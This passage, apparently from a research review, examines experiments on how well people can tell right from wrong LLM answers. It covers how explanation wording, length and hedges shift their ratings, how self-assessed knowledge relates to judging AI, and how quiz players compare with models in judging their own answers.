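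In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of explanations and clickable sources. Their 308 participants each answered eight questions, choosing between two possible answers after reading a response to each question from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared right and wrong responses in mid-2024 with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, both running GPT-4o. Participants rated their confidence in their own answer rather than Theta's, again from 1 to 7. But because there were only two options, people who chose the same answer as Theta presumably thought Theta's answer was more likely to be right than wrong.

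Both studies therefore show how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. One can calculate an AUC from these two shares, counting ties as half.

| Study and what people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues: answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.531 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.605 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.575 |
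| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.580 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.604 |
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.445 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.477 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.526 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.515 |

With DeepSeek R1, people who saw reasoning or arguments had AUCs of 0.575 to 0.605, close to the 0.59 to 0.60 in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the problems differed and a yes/no verdict contains less information than a probability. Still, full access to a model's reasoning evidently didn't make non-experts good judges of its answers.

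Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. People who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. False trust, the researchers' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lower with a trace (41.9%) than without any explanation (47.3%). The groups were small, though, and the 95% confidence intervals for these two figures overlap widely, so the traces may have made no difference to false trust.

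People were least likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw arguments for and against it. They also made significantly more correct judgements than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032 in the researchers' statistical model). But people who saw the trace were right just as often, so the study gives little reason to prefer either format if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one.

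One result does support the researchers' concern about persuasion. Participants also said whether each trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they said it had helped, compared with 35.6% when they said it had not. But they judged only 55.8% of the answers correctly when they said the trace had helped, compared with 66.7% when it had not, so feeling that they had followed the reasoning was apparently a poor sign that the answer was right.

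The AUCs below 0.5 in the study by Kim and colleagues come from the choice of questions. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of people in a trial had answered correctly, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young (echidnas also lay eggs). People's intuitions favoured the wrong answer, so they agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong, and only the differences between the rows are informative. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Sources helped even though participants clicked on them only about a quarter of the time.

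People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. In one of these, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Readers can evidently use clues in an explanation when they can recognise them.

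*Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study of flawed reasoning chains, suggests one reason people miss errors in a model's reasoning. Participants who agreed with a model's conclusion tended to trust it even when the reasoning contained errors, and were less likely to examine that reasoning. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared two responses to the same query and chose the one they found more trustworthy. Many chose the lower-quality response when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

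*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) measured people's confidence as a percentage, but in their own answers rather than the model's. After participants saw a language model's answer, their accuracy rose from 63.0% to 69.0% and their average confidence from 66.7% to 77.7%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 3.7 to 8.7 points. Among those who also saw the model's stated confidence, the gap grew from 6.1 to 14.6 points. For people who adopted the model's answer, confidence in their own answer is also confidence in the model's, so the result points in the same direction as the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. But the averages include people who kept a different answer, so they don't show how confident people were in the model's answer.

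Repeating the study with a current model might also produce a different discrimination gap because the model's confidence has changed. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports AUCs for GPT-5.4 on MMLU that range from 0.82 in applied subjects to 0.54 in formal ones. In formal subjects, people who did no better than the participants who rated GPT-3.5 might match or beat the model.

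## How the wording and length of an explanation change the rating

In the first experiment, people read whatever explanation a model gave by default, so the results couldn't show which features of the text affected their ratings. Steyvers and colleagues ran two more experiments in which they controlled how certain the explanations sounded. In one of these, they also controlled the length of the explanations.

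### Three levels of certainty and three lengths

In Experiment 2, 179 new participants each rated 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. The researchers gave each model its own answer and told it to explain why it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of it. Each explanation came in three lengths: a long version, a short version in which the model had to use as few words as possible, and a bare statement of certainty without reasons. The median length was 115 words for GPT-3.5's long explanations and 34 for its short ones. The bare statements had about nine words.

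Each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, but each participant saw it only once. The model's real confidence didn't affect which version people saw. A participant could therefore read an explanation that expressed certainty about an answer to which GPT-3.5 had assigned a low probability, or uncertainty about one to which it had assigned 0.95.

For the question about two colliding carts, the bare statements ranged from "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" to "I am sure that the answer is [A]", where A is velocity, the right answer. The short high-certainty version added that velocity is "conserved in collisions", which is false (momentum is). The short low-certainty version added that the carts' velocities might differ before and after the collision, which is irrelevant to the question, and then named D, linear momentum, as the correct answer. GPT-3.5 had been prompted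 to give reasons to doubt a correct answer, so it made some up. A low rating for this text could reflect the contradiction as much as the words "not sure".

Experiment 3 tests wording more cleanly. The model rewrote its default explanations to sound very sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and 81 people read these versions before rating answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. The unsure version of the cart explanation opens with "I am not entirely sure, but I believe the answer is [A] Velocity" and then repeats the original reasoning almost word for word.

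### What raised the ratings

In Experiment 2, people rated all three models' answers higher when the certainty stated in the explanation was "somewhat sure" than when it was "not sure", and higher still when it was "sure". Each difference had a Bayes factor above 100, which means the data were more than 100 times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none.

Long explanations also led to higher ratings than short ones (Bayes factor of 25), and short ones led to higher ratings than bare statements (Bayes factor above 100). The same answers appeared at every length, so accuracy was equal, and well-calibrated people would have given the same average rating at each length. Extra detail can be a good reason to raise or lower the rating of a particular answer, but if readers know how much weight to give it, these changes should roughly cancel out over many answers.

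The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence that length made no difference to this ability. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants processed the explanations at a shallow level and relied on simple cues such as length. Many participants may have lacked the knowledge to evaluate the content, since noticing an error such as the claim that velocity is conserved in collisions takes some physics.

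Both AUCs are below the 0.59 to 0.60 that people achieved with default explanations. This is expected because the stated certainty was unrelated to the model's confidence, so anyone who relied on the wording was following a random cue.

Participants agreed only moderately about how much the wording and length mattered. When the researchers compared people's average ratings for each of the nine versions, the typical correlation between two people was about 0.55 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 for trivia. Such disagreement is a problem for methods that turn a model's confidence into a standard phrase, because a phrase that is right for the average reader can still mislead many individuals. For example, *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) chooses phrases using a 2022 meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite".

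### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Since people respond to stated certainty, a model could help them by sounding sure only when its confidence is high. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with a rule that compares the model's confidence, p, with two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂:

- if p ≤ θ₁, use the "not sure" explanation
- if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂, use the "somewhat sure" explanation
- if p > θ₂, use the "sure" explanation

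For GPT-3.5 in Experiment 2, the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a confidence of 0.70 would get "somewhat sure" and one with 0.60 would get "not sure". The table compares people's ratings of default explanations with their ratings of explanations that matched the rule.

| Model and explanations | ECE of people's ratings | AUC of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, default | 0.264 | 0.589 |
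| GPT-3.5, matched (Experiment 2) | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| GPT-3.5, matched (Experiment 3) | 0.158 | 0.678 |
| PaLM 2, default | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| PaLM 2, matched (Experiment 2) | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| PaLM 2, matched (Experiment 3) | 0.195 | 0.689 |
| GPT-4o mini, default | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| GPT-4o mini, matched (Experiment 2) | 0.111 | 0.689 |

For GPT-3.5, the calibration gap shrank from 0.160 to 0.046 and the discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057. For GPT-4o mini, people's ratings became better calibrated than the model's own confidence, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.141.

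The AUCs were higher because the wording gave people a rough version of the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct, and they adjusted their ratings accordingly. They had not become better at evaluating explanations. How much people can gain this way depends on how accurate the model's estimate is.

### How much of the improvement would last

The researchers simulated a system that followed the rule by keeping only the ratings for which the randomly chosen wording happened to match it, so no participant actually used such a system. With three levels of certainty, that is about a third of the data, or roughly 13 of each participant's 40 ratings. Participants also read many explanations that didn't match the rule, and they never learned which answers were right. People using a real system that hedged consistently might learn to take its hedges more seriously, or they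 might start to ignore them because the rule would have GPT-3.5 say "not sure" for around half of the study's questions.

The researchers also chose the thresholds using the same ratings they then used to measure the effect. For each model, they tried a grid of values and kept the pair that gave the best combination of ECE and AUC. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the thresholds to chance features of these data. Choosing the thresholds with half of the participants and testing them on the other half would have avoided this.

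Steyvers and colleagues reply that the result isn't very sensitive to the thresholds. Averaged over every pair of thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5 in Experiment 2, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, both better than the 0.264 and 0.589 for default explanations. The average improvement was a little over half of the improvement with the tuned thresholds. For 52% of the pairs, there was at least moderate evidence of a better AUC.

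This is a reasonable defence of the direction of the effect, but not of its full size. The average also includes poor choices, such as thresholds so high that the model rarely sounds sure, so a sensible pair of thresholds chosen in advance would probably do better than 0.649. An AUC between 0.65 and 0.69 seems a fair estimate for GPT-3.5.

Explanation length could also have caused the improvement in calibration in Experiment 2. The rule ignored length, so about a third of the matched explanations were bare statements, which lower people's ratings whatever the stated certainty. Because people had been overconfident, lower ratings alone would have reduced the ECE. Experiment 3 largely addresses this concern because it didn't vary length, and its matched explanations improved calibration by a similar amount for GPT-3.5 and by more for PaLM 2.

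### Why people's own answers didn't improve

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's ratings in the multiple-choice groups, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. A hedge can make someone doubt that the carts share the same velocity, but it doesn't help them decide whether the right answer is kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum.

An AI system's expressions of doubt can help people who have another way to find the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 Mechanical Turk workers eight yes/no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw responses presented as coming from a fictional search engine. The researchers had obtained these from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and they were right for four of the eight questions. In one group, half of the responses began with a first-person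 hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | Own answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
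| No AI | 58.4% | not asked | 74.2% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They still improved people's answers because the AI was right only half the time, while people working without it were right 74.2% of the time. Almost anything that made people rely less on this AI would have had the same effect. In the first-person group, for instance, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged responses and 23% of the others. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same hedges would mostly have cast doubt on correct answers.

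Impersonal hedges raised the share of participants who answered correctly from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but the evidence is mixed. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, but the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement, confidence or accuracy. Within each hedged group, people agreed less with hedged responses than with unhedged ones, and, contrary to the conclusion, the drop was larger with impersonal hedges (about 14 percentage points) than with first-person ones (about 6). The two groups differed most clearly in how much people wanted to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company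 might therefore hesitate to make its chatbot say "I'm not sure" as often as it should.

### How people read an answer without a hedge

Most answers contain no statement of certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested how people interpret such answers. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the beginning of each reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's…". The participants chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on unsure ones about 10% of the time. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", as often as on confident ones.

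People therefore seem to take a lack of hedging as a sign of confidence, which may help explain why default explanations earned such high ratings. Training may also encourage chatbots to give plain answers. Developers often use a reward model, a program trained on people's preferences, to score a chatbot's responses during training. Zhou and colleagues tested one reward model and found average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident ones and −1.86 for unsure ones.

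In three further groups of 25, people saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each of 50 rounds whether their decision had been right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking the answer up. When Marvin sounded sure of every right answer and unsure of every wrong one, people made the correct choice 97% of the time. The researchers excluded the worst-performing 20% of participants to remove careless ones, which raises this figure.

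In a second group, Marvin sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. People made the correct choice in 76% of those rounds, about the same as the 75% they would have achieved by always trusting the wording. Only 66% of the confident answers were right, but relying on one still earned an average of 0.32 points, compared with zero for looking it up, so people would have earned the most points by relying on all of them. They relied on 81%, which Zhou and colleagues describe as overreliance because it was higher than the share that were right.

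In the last 30 rounds, the wording again matched the answers perfectly, but this group chose correctly only 86% of the time. A third group, for whom Marvin had at first sounded unsure of five right answers, recovered to 98%. Each group was small, but a few confident mistakes may do more lasting damage to the usefulness of stated certainty than a few needless hedges.

### Hedges in the wrong places

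In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked people for a probability instead of a choice. Their 210 participants in the UK rated how likely an AI was to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. They read recorded conversations in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place and GPT-4.1 then reported that it had done so. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

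Each participant saw one of five versions of GPT-4.1's messages. The first was the original message. The second added a precise description of the chosen piece. The third also added hedges to about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones, so the researchers had to know the correct answers. The fourth used the original message but let participants see the board. The fifth combined the description with hedges wherever GPT-4.1's estimates were spread widely over several pieces.

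| What participants saw | Average rating | Right choices rated higher than wrong ones by | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 77.6 | −0.1 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Description | 67.3 | 16.8 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description and hedges on wrong choices | 56.1 | 27.7 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Original message and board | 53.7 | 26.6 | 64.8% | 30.1% |
| Description and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 61.5 | 8.8 | 60.1% | 50.2% |

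With the original messages, people overestimated GPT-4.1 by about 41 points and couldn't tell its right choices from its wrong ones (AUC 0.50). Adding a description of about five words lowered their ratings and made them better at telling the two apart. Longer explanations had the opposite effect in Experiment 2. The person giving the instructions knows which piece they want and can compare it with the description, but someone who knows no physics can't check an explanation of a collision.

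Hedges placed only on wrong choices helped further, but no real system can place them so accurately. GPT-4.1's own uncertainty predicted its errors on these moves no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5, compared with about 0.75 for the models whose confidence Steyvers and colleagues had used to set the wording. When Poelitz and colleagues based the hedges on that uncertainty, people did worse than with the description alone, because they accepted far fewer right choices and only slightly fewer wrong ones.

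## Whether people who think they know the topic judge better

Someone who knows physics should be able to notice errors in an explanation of a collision that other readers miss. Steyvers and colleagues examined whether people who say they know a topic rate a model's answers more accurately.

### Self-ratings by topic

At the end of the experiments, Steyvers and colleagues asked participants what percentage of similar questions they would expect to answer correctly in each topic. For the ten multiple-choice subjects, the median estimates ranged from 30% (in subjects including high-school physics) to 45% (in subjects including high-school world history). Most people therefore claimed to know little, which was realistic for non-experts on these questions. They evidently thought the model knew far more, given how highly they rated its answers.

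The researchers then divided participants into those who put their own accuracy above 50% and those who put it below. They did this separately for each topic, so the same person could be in the higher group for history and the lower group for physics. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Self-rated accuracy in the topic | AUC of ratings | ECE of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 0.600 | 0.289 |
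| Below 50% | 0.579 | 0.292 |

People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the Bayes factor for this difference was below 1, so the data did not support a real difference. Calibration was practically the same in both groups, and the researchers found no effect for PaLM 2 either. They conclude that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at estimating the model's performance in it.

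That wording is a little too strong. By the paper's own standard, a Bayes factor must be below 1/3 to count as moderate evidence of no difference, but the paper reports only that it was below 1. The comparison also had little data. Every median was 45% or lower, so fewer than half of the participants were in the higher group for any topic, and each person rated only about four answers per topic.

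Still, the difference is tiny compared with what real knowledge could achieve. Suppose someone knows the answers to a share k of the questions, rates the model's answers to those questions at exactly 0 or 1, and does no better than the lower group on the rest. This person can fail to separate a right answer from a wrong one only when they know neither question, so

AUC = 1 − (1 − k)² × (1 − 0.579)

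An AUC of 0.600 requires knowing only 2.5% of the answers (k). But a person who would score 60% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest must know 47% of them, which would give an AUC of 0.88. Real knowledge is seldom all or nothing, and someone who can only rule out one or two options would gain less. Even so, the higher group probably either knew much less than they claimed or made little use of their knowledge after reading the explanation.

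### What self-ratings leave out

The experiment can't separate those two possibilities because nobody tested the participants without the model's help. Few of them were experts, so the experiment compares people who thought they knew very little with people who thought they knew somewhat more.

Another problem is that participants rated their knowledge after reading 40 explanations, and an explanation that is easy to follow can make a subject feel familiar. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people performed better with AI but overestimated their performance by more than the AI had improved it. The low medians suggest that participants here did not overestimate their knowledge that much on average, but some may have rated themselves above the 50% line because of what they had just read. Researchers could avoid this by asking people to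 rate their knowledge before the first question, or by giving them a short test in each topic without AI.

Experts' ratings of their own familiarity with a topic can also be uninformative about how well they judge it. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts made 384 ratings and reported how familiar they were with what they were judging, on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between their familiarity and whether their rating was correct was 0.013, which is practically zero. However, these experts weren't judging an AI's answers.

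### Whether people judge an AI by their own ability

People might also use their own knowledge as a starting point for guessing what an AI knows. Kelly and colleagues tested this with the trivia participants' estimates of their own and their counterpart's scores. They used item response theory again, this time to compare three possible links between the two:

- **Undifferentiated.** People expect the counterpart to have the same ability as themselves and to find the same questions hard.
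- **Differentiated by ability.** People expect the counterpart to find the same questions hard, but to be better or worse than themselves in each topic.
- **Fully differentiated.** People judge the counterpart's ability and the difficulty of the questions for it independently of their own.

The researchers fitted each version to the earlier rounds and measured how much probability it gave to participants' estimates in the next round. The table shows the typical probability, calculated from the published averages, for participants who got feedback.

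| Version | Estimates of another person | Estimates of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Undifferentiated | 7% | 3% |
| Differentiated by ability | 14% | 11% |
| Fully differentiated | 12% | 12% |
| Equal probability for every score | 8% | 8% |

The undifferentiated version did worse than giving every score the same probability, so people didn't assume that others know what they know. The version with shared difficulty and different abilities fitted best for human counterparts, while the fully differentiated version fitted best for the AI. Kelly and colleagues take the AI result as evidence that people's views of themselves matter less when they judge an AI. But the margin for the AI was very small, and participants may still have relied partly on their own sense of difficulty.

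The estimates made without feedback give clearer support. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set also expected another person to score lower on it, but their estimates for the AI barely varied with the score they gave themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern with school maths, where forecasts for ChatGPT fell less steeply than forecasts for people as problems got harder for humans.

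Participants who gave themselves low scores expected their counterpart to do better, while those who gave themselves high scores expected it to do slightly worse. Kelly and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that people think they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at hard ones. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since someone who gives themselves all 12 points can't give anyone else a higher score.

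The version with different abilities also estimates how much better than themselves people thought their counterpart was. These are the differences for the accurate counterparts, in the units of item response theory:

| Topic | Another person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Art history | 0.83 | 1.63 |
| Video games | 0.38 | 1.19 |
| Cities | 0.79 | 1.72 |
| Maths | 0.75 | 1.69 |

For questions about cities, Kelly and colleagues calculate that a typical participant rated another person's chance of success 16 percentage points above their own, and the AI's 27 points above their own. The other people and the AI were almost equally accurate. The advantage participants gave the AI over another person was nearly constant, at 0.8 to 0.9 units in every topic. They seem to have given it a fixed bonus for being an AI, rather than expecting it to be especially good at, say, maths.

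Participants also judged themselves poorly. Those with an inaccurate counterpart outscored it by about 3 points out of 12, but after 16 rounds of feedback they still predicted similar scores for both. People can't learn much about an AI by comparing it with themselves if they misjudge their own ability.

### Overestimating oneself and ignoring advice

Studies that compare people's self-assessments with their measured performance are mostly about reliance, which is whether people follow an AI's advice. Reliance can differ even between people with the same opinion of the AI. Two people may both think that an AI is right 70% of the time, but the one who expects to be right 40% of the time should usually follow it, and the one who expects to be right 90% of the time should usually keep their own answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites a strategy game experiment in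 which players who considered themselves very familiar with the task trusted an intelligent assistant more than others did, but relied on it less.

He and colleagues wanted to know whether people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. They gave 249 people on Prolific difficult logic questions with four options each. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. These are the results for the first batch, grouped by how that estimate compared with the actual score:

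| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it exactly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The researchers conclude that people who overestimate their performance rely less on AI and do worse as a result, but the causation could easily run the other way. Participants estimated their scores on the answers they gave after seeing the advice. Anyone who ignored good advice got a lower score, which made any given estimate more likely to be too high. If all 249 participants had estimated four out of six, those who scored three or less would have counted as overestimators even though everyone gave the same estimate.

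The last row of the table supports this reading. Overestimators were the least likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, although people who trust themselves too much should be the most likely to. They did worse in both situations, as we would expect from a group defined partly by its low scores.

Some participants then got a tutorial in which they answered four more questions, saw the correct answers and read explanations of their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average error in estimating their score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 in the second batch. The overestimators' accuracy rose from 46% to 51% (not a significant change), and the underestimators' accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators too sure of themselves, or made them less willing to rely on the AI by showing them that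 it makes mistakes.

A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. With only six questions, luck has a large effect on the score. People who underestimated their first score had often been lucky, and people who overestimated it had often been unlucky, so both groups' scores would tend to move towards the average next time even without a tutorial. The before-and-after comparison included only people who had received the tutorial. When the researchers compared everyone who had received the tutorial with everyone who hadn't on the second batch, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

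### Knowing how accurate one is

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) avoided the circularity by measuring self-knowledge on one set of questions and the benefit of AI on another. Its 732 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. Reporting honestly gave them the best chance of winning a $5 bonus. In half of the rounds, 493 participants also saw an AI's estimate, and the other 239 never did.

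The rounds without AI provided two measures of each person. Ability was the share of photographs for which their probability was on the right side of 50%. Calibration was the difference between their average confidence and that share, so someone who was 76% confident on average but right 65% of the time was off by 11 points. This measure is cruder than ECE because overconfidence on some photographs can cancel out underconfidence on others, but the researchers report similar results with another definition.

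The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. Less able people gained more, and among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more, by 1.4 points per standard deviation. People with low ability and good calibration gained nearly 10 points, while people with high ability and poor calibration gained about 3.

Good self-knowledge may not be the reason, however. About 80% of the participants were overconfident, so at a given level of ability, better calibration mostly meant lower confidence. Less confident people presumably gave more weight to the AI, which helped because it was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Of the participants who had its help, 68% would have done better by copying it every time. Consistent with this explanation, more confident people did worse than less confident people on photographs that the AI judged correctly,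 but better on those it got wrong. An experiment with an AI that was worse than most people could show whether accurate self-assessment itself helps, or whether lower confidence helped only because this AI was so accurate.

Philip Marx, one of the researchers, says that AI "rewards those who understand when to rely on it" in INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), a press release for the version published in *Management Science*. The experiment didn't measure that understanding directly, because participants gave probabilities about faces, never about whether the AI was right. They had also been told that the AI was well calibrated and better than the average person, information that few chatbot users get.

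*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports an experiment that helped some participants bring their confidence in their own predictions into line with their accuracy, which Caplin and colleagues did not try to do. When these participants disagreed with an AI, they more often chose whichever prediction, their own or the AI's, was made with more confidence. Their final accuracy was higher than the AI's 75%, while that of the group without this help was not. But they had already averaged 78% before seeing the AI's suggestions, so the help had probably improved their own predictions as well as their use of advice.

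### Radiologists

Judging ages from photographs requires no training. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked for the same pattern in experts. Martin, who had also worked on the study of faces, used existing data from 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists gave probabilities for findings such as a collapsed lung or a rib fracture, and Martin counted these probabilities as correct when they agreed with a panel of five expert radiologists.

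AI assistance raised the radiologists' accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points (p = 0.026), about as much as the average gain. Calibration was unrelated to the gain when accuracy was not taken into account. The more accurate radiologists tended to be better calibrated but had less to gain, so the two associations cancelled out.

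The result is fragile because Martin did not register the analysis in advance, and the association was no longer significant when he measured calibration with ECE (p = 0.24) or used only the largest of the three groups of radiologists (p = 0.17). The association had the same direction in every version of the analysis, so it is a reasonable hypothesis to test in a new experiment. Like the participants who judged faces, the radiologists never said how likely the AI was to be right, so they might have used its predictions well without being able to tell which ones were wrong.

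## How well models judge their own answers

The radiologists' calibration describes how well they judged their own X-ray readings, which is a different skill from judging an AI's predictions. Researchers who study confidence often confuse these skills with each other or with a model's ability to judge its own answers.

### Who judges whose answers

People can judge an AI's answers or their own, and a model can judge its own answers. Comparing each pair of these judgments helps answer a different question.

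| Estimates compared | What they have in common | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| People about a model's answers, and the model about the same answers | The answers | Whether readers miss something that the model's confidence reflects |
| People about their own answers, and a model about its own | The questions | Whether people or models are better at judging themselves |
| People about a model's answers, and the same people about their own | The people | Whether an AI is harder to judge than oneself |

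Steyvers and colleagues measured the calibration gap by comparing people's ratings with the model's confidence in the same answers. This is a fair comparison of two signals that a user might rely on, but the model's confidence comes from the process that produced the answer, while readers have only the text. Nobody in the experiment rated their own answers, so it can't show that models judge their own answers better than people judge theirs.

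To compare how well people and models judge their own answers, researchers need to give both the same questions and collect their confidence estimates on the same scale and at the same point, either before or after answering. Differences in how accurately they answer can still affect the scores.

### A quiz that players can interrupt

In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and models judge their own answers, using 243 trivia questions. Each question gives at least five sentences of increasingly easy clues to one answer, and teams may interrupt ("buzz") at any point. For example, one question starts with an artist who cloned part of a man's body using a relative's genes, and ends by asking for a Dutch painter's portraits of himself with a bandaged ear. GPT-4o buzzed early with "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points, while a human team buzzed later with the right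 answer and earned 10.

A team that buzzes is therefore betting that its current guess is right. With these rewards, buzzing raises a team's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above one third, if we ignore the opponent and the value of waiting for more clues. So a team can buzz wrongly quite often without being overconfident.

The researchers held three live competitions with 17 teams of experienced trivia players. The teams played 55 matches against GPT-4o, GPT-4 or the small open model Mistral 7B, and 38 against each other. These matches produced 1,749 data points. To determine in advance when each model would buzz, the researchers recorded its guess and token-based confidence after each clue and set a confidence threshold. In a separate survey, 15 players gave a guess after every clue and said whether they would buzz.

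For most of a question, the best models were more accurate than all but the top quarter of players, but human teams generally had a better balance of correct and incorrect buzzes. In the survey, players whose current guess was right were more than 50% likely to buzz on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. Players were also usually less likely than models to buzz when their guess was wrong.

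Sung and colleagues conclude that people are generally better calibrated than models. In this report's terms, the buzzes show discrimination, meaning that players separated their right guesses from their wrong ones better than the models did. A buzz isn't a probability, so there is no human ECE to compare with the models' figures, which ranged from 0.22 for GPT-4o's stated confidence to 0.83 for Llama 2's token-based confidence.

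The questions were also designed to fool models. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they wrote, and had instructions to keep it from answering correctly until at least the second-to-last sentence. The researchers set the models' buzzing thresholds using older questions that were not designed this way, so poor thresholds may explain some of the early buzzes. GPT-4o still had a slightly better ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes than the human players in every subject category, while GPT-4 had a worse ratio in all of them.

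The researchers also propose a score for models, CalScore, which gives more weight to clues that few people can answer from:

CalScore = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c)

Here c is the model's confidence, and g is 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. h is the share of human buzzes up to that clue that were correct, and r rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. A confident mistake on an early clue raises the score the most, because people who don't know the answer are unlikely to catch it.

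However, CalScore can reward overconfidence. If a guess has a probability p of being right, the expected value of g × c is c(2p − 1), which is highest at c = 1 whenever p is above 0.5. A model with a 60% chance of being right would therefore get a higher expected score by reporting a confidence of 1 than by reporting 0.6. The finding about people doesn't depend on this score, since it comes from the buzzes.

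### Why people can judge themselves well and an AI badly

Quiz players can tell whether a name came to mind at once, whether it fits something they remember reading, or whether they are choosing between two possibilities. A person reading GPT-3.5's explanation has no such evidence about its answer. People can therefore be good at judging their own answers and still reach an AUC of only 0.59 when judging a model's.

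The people were different too. The quiz players were used to deciding when to buzz and learned immediately whether they were right, whereas the participants who rated GPT-3.5 were mostly non-experts and got no feedback. People without such practice can judge themselves poorly, as most participants did in Caplin and colleagues' study of faces.

After playing against the models, several players described GPT-4 as "too aggressive", and one said the models knew a lot but were bad at judging how well they knew it. These comments suggest that people can notice a model's overconfidence when they repeatedly see it bet on an answer and lose.

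### Experts and models on the same scientific questions

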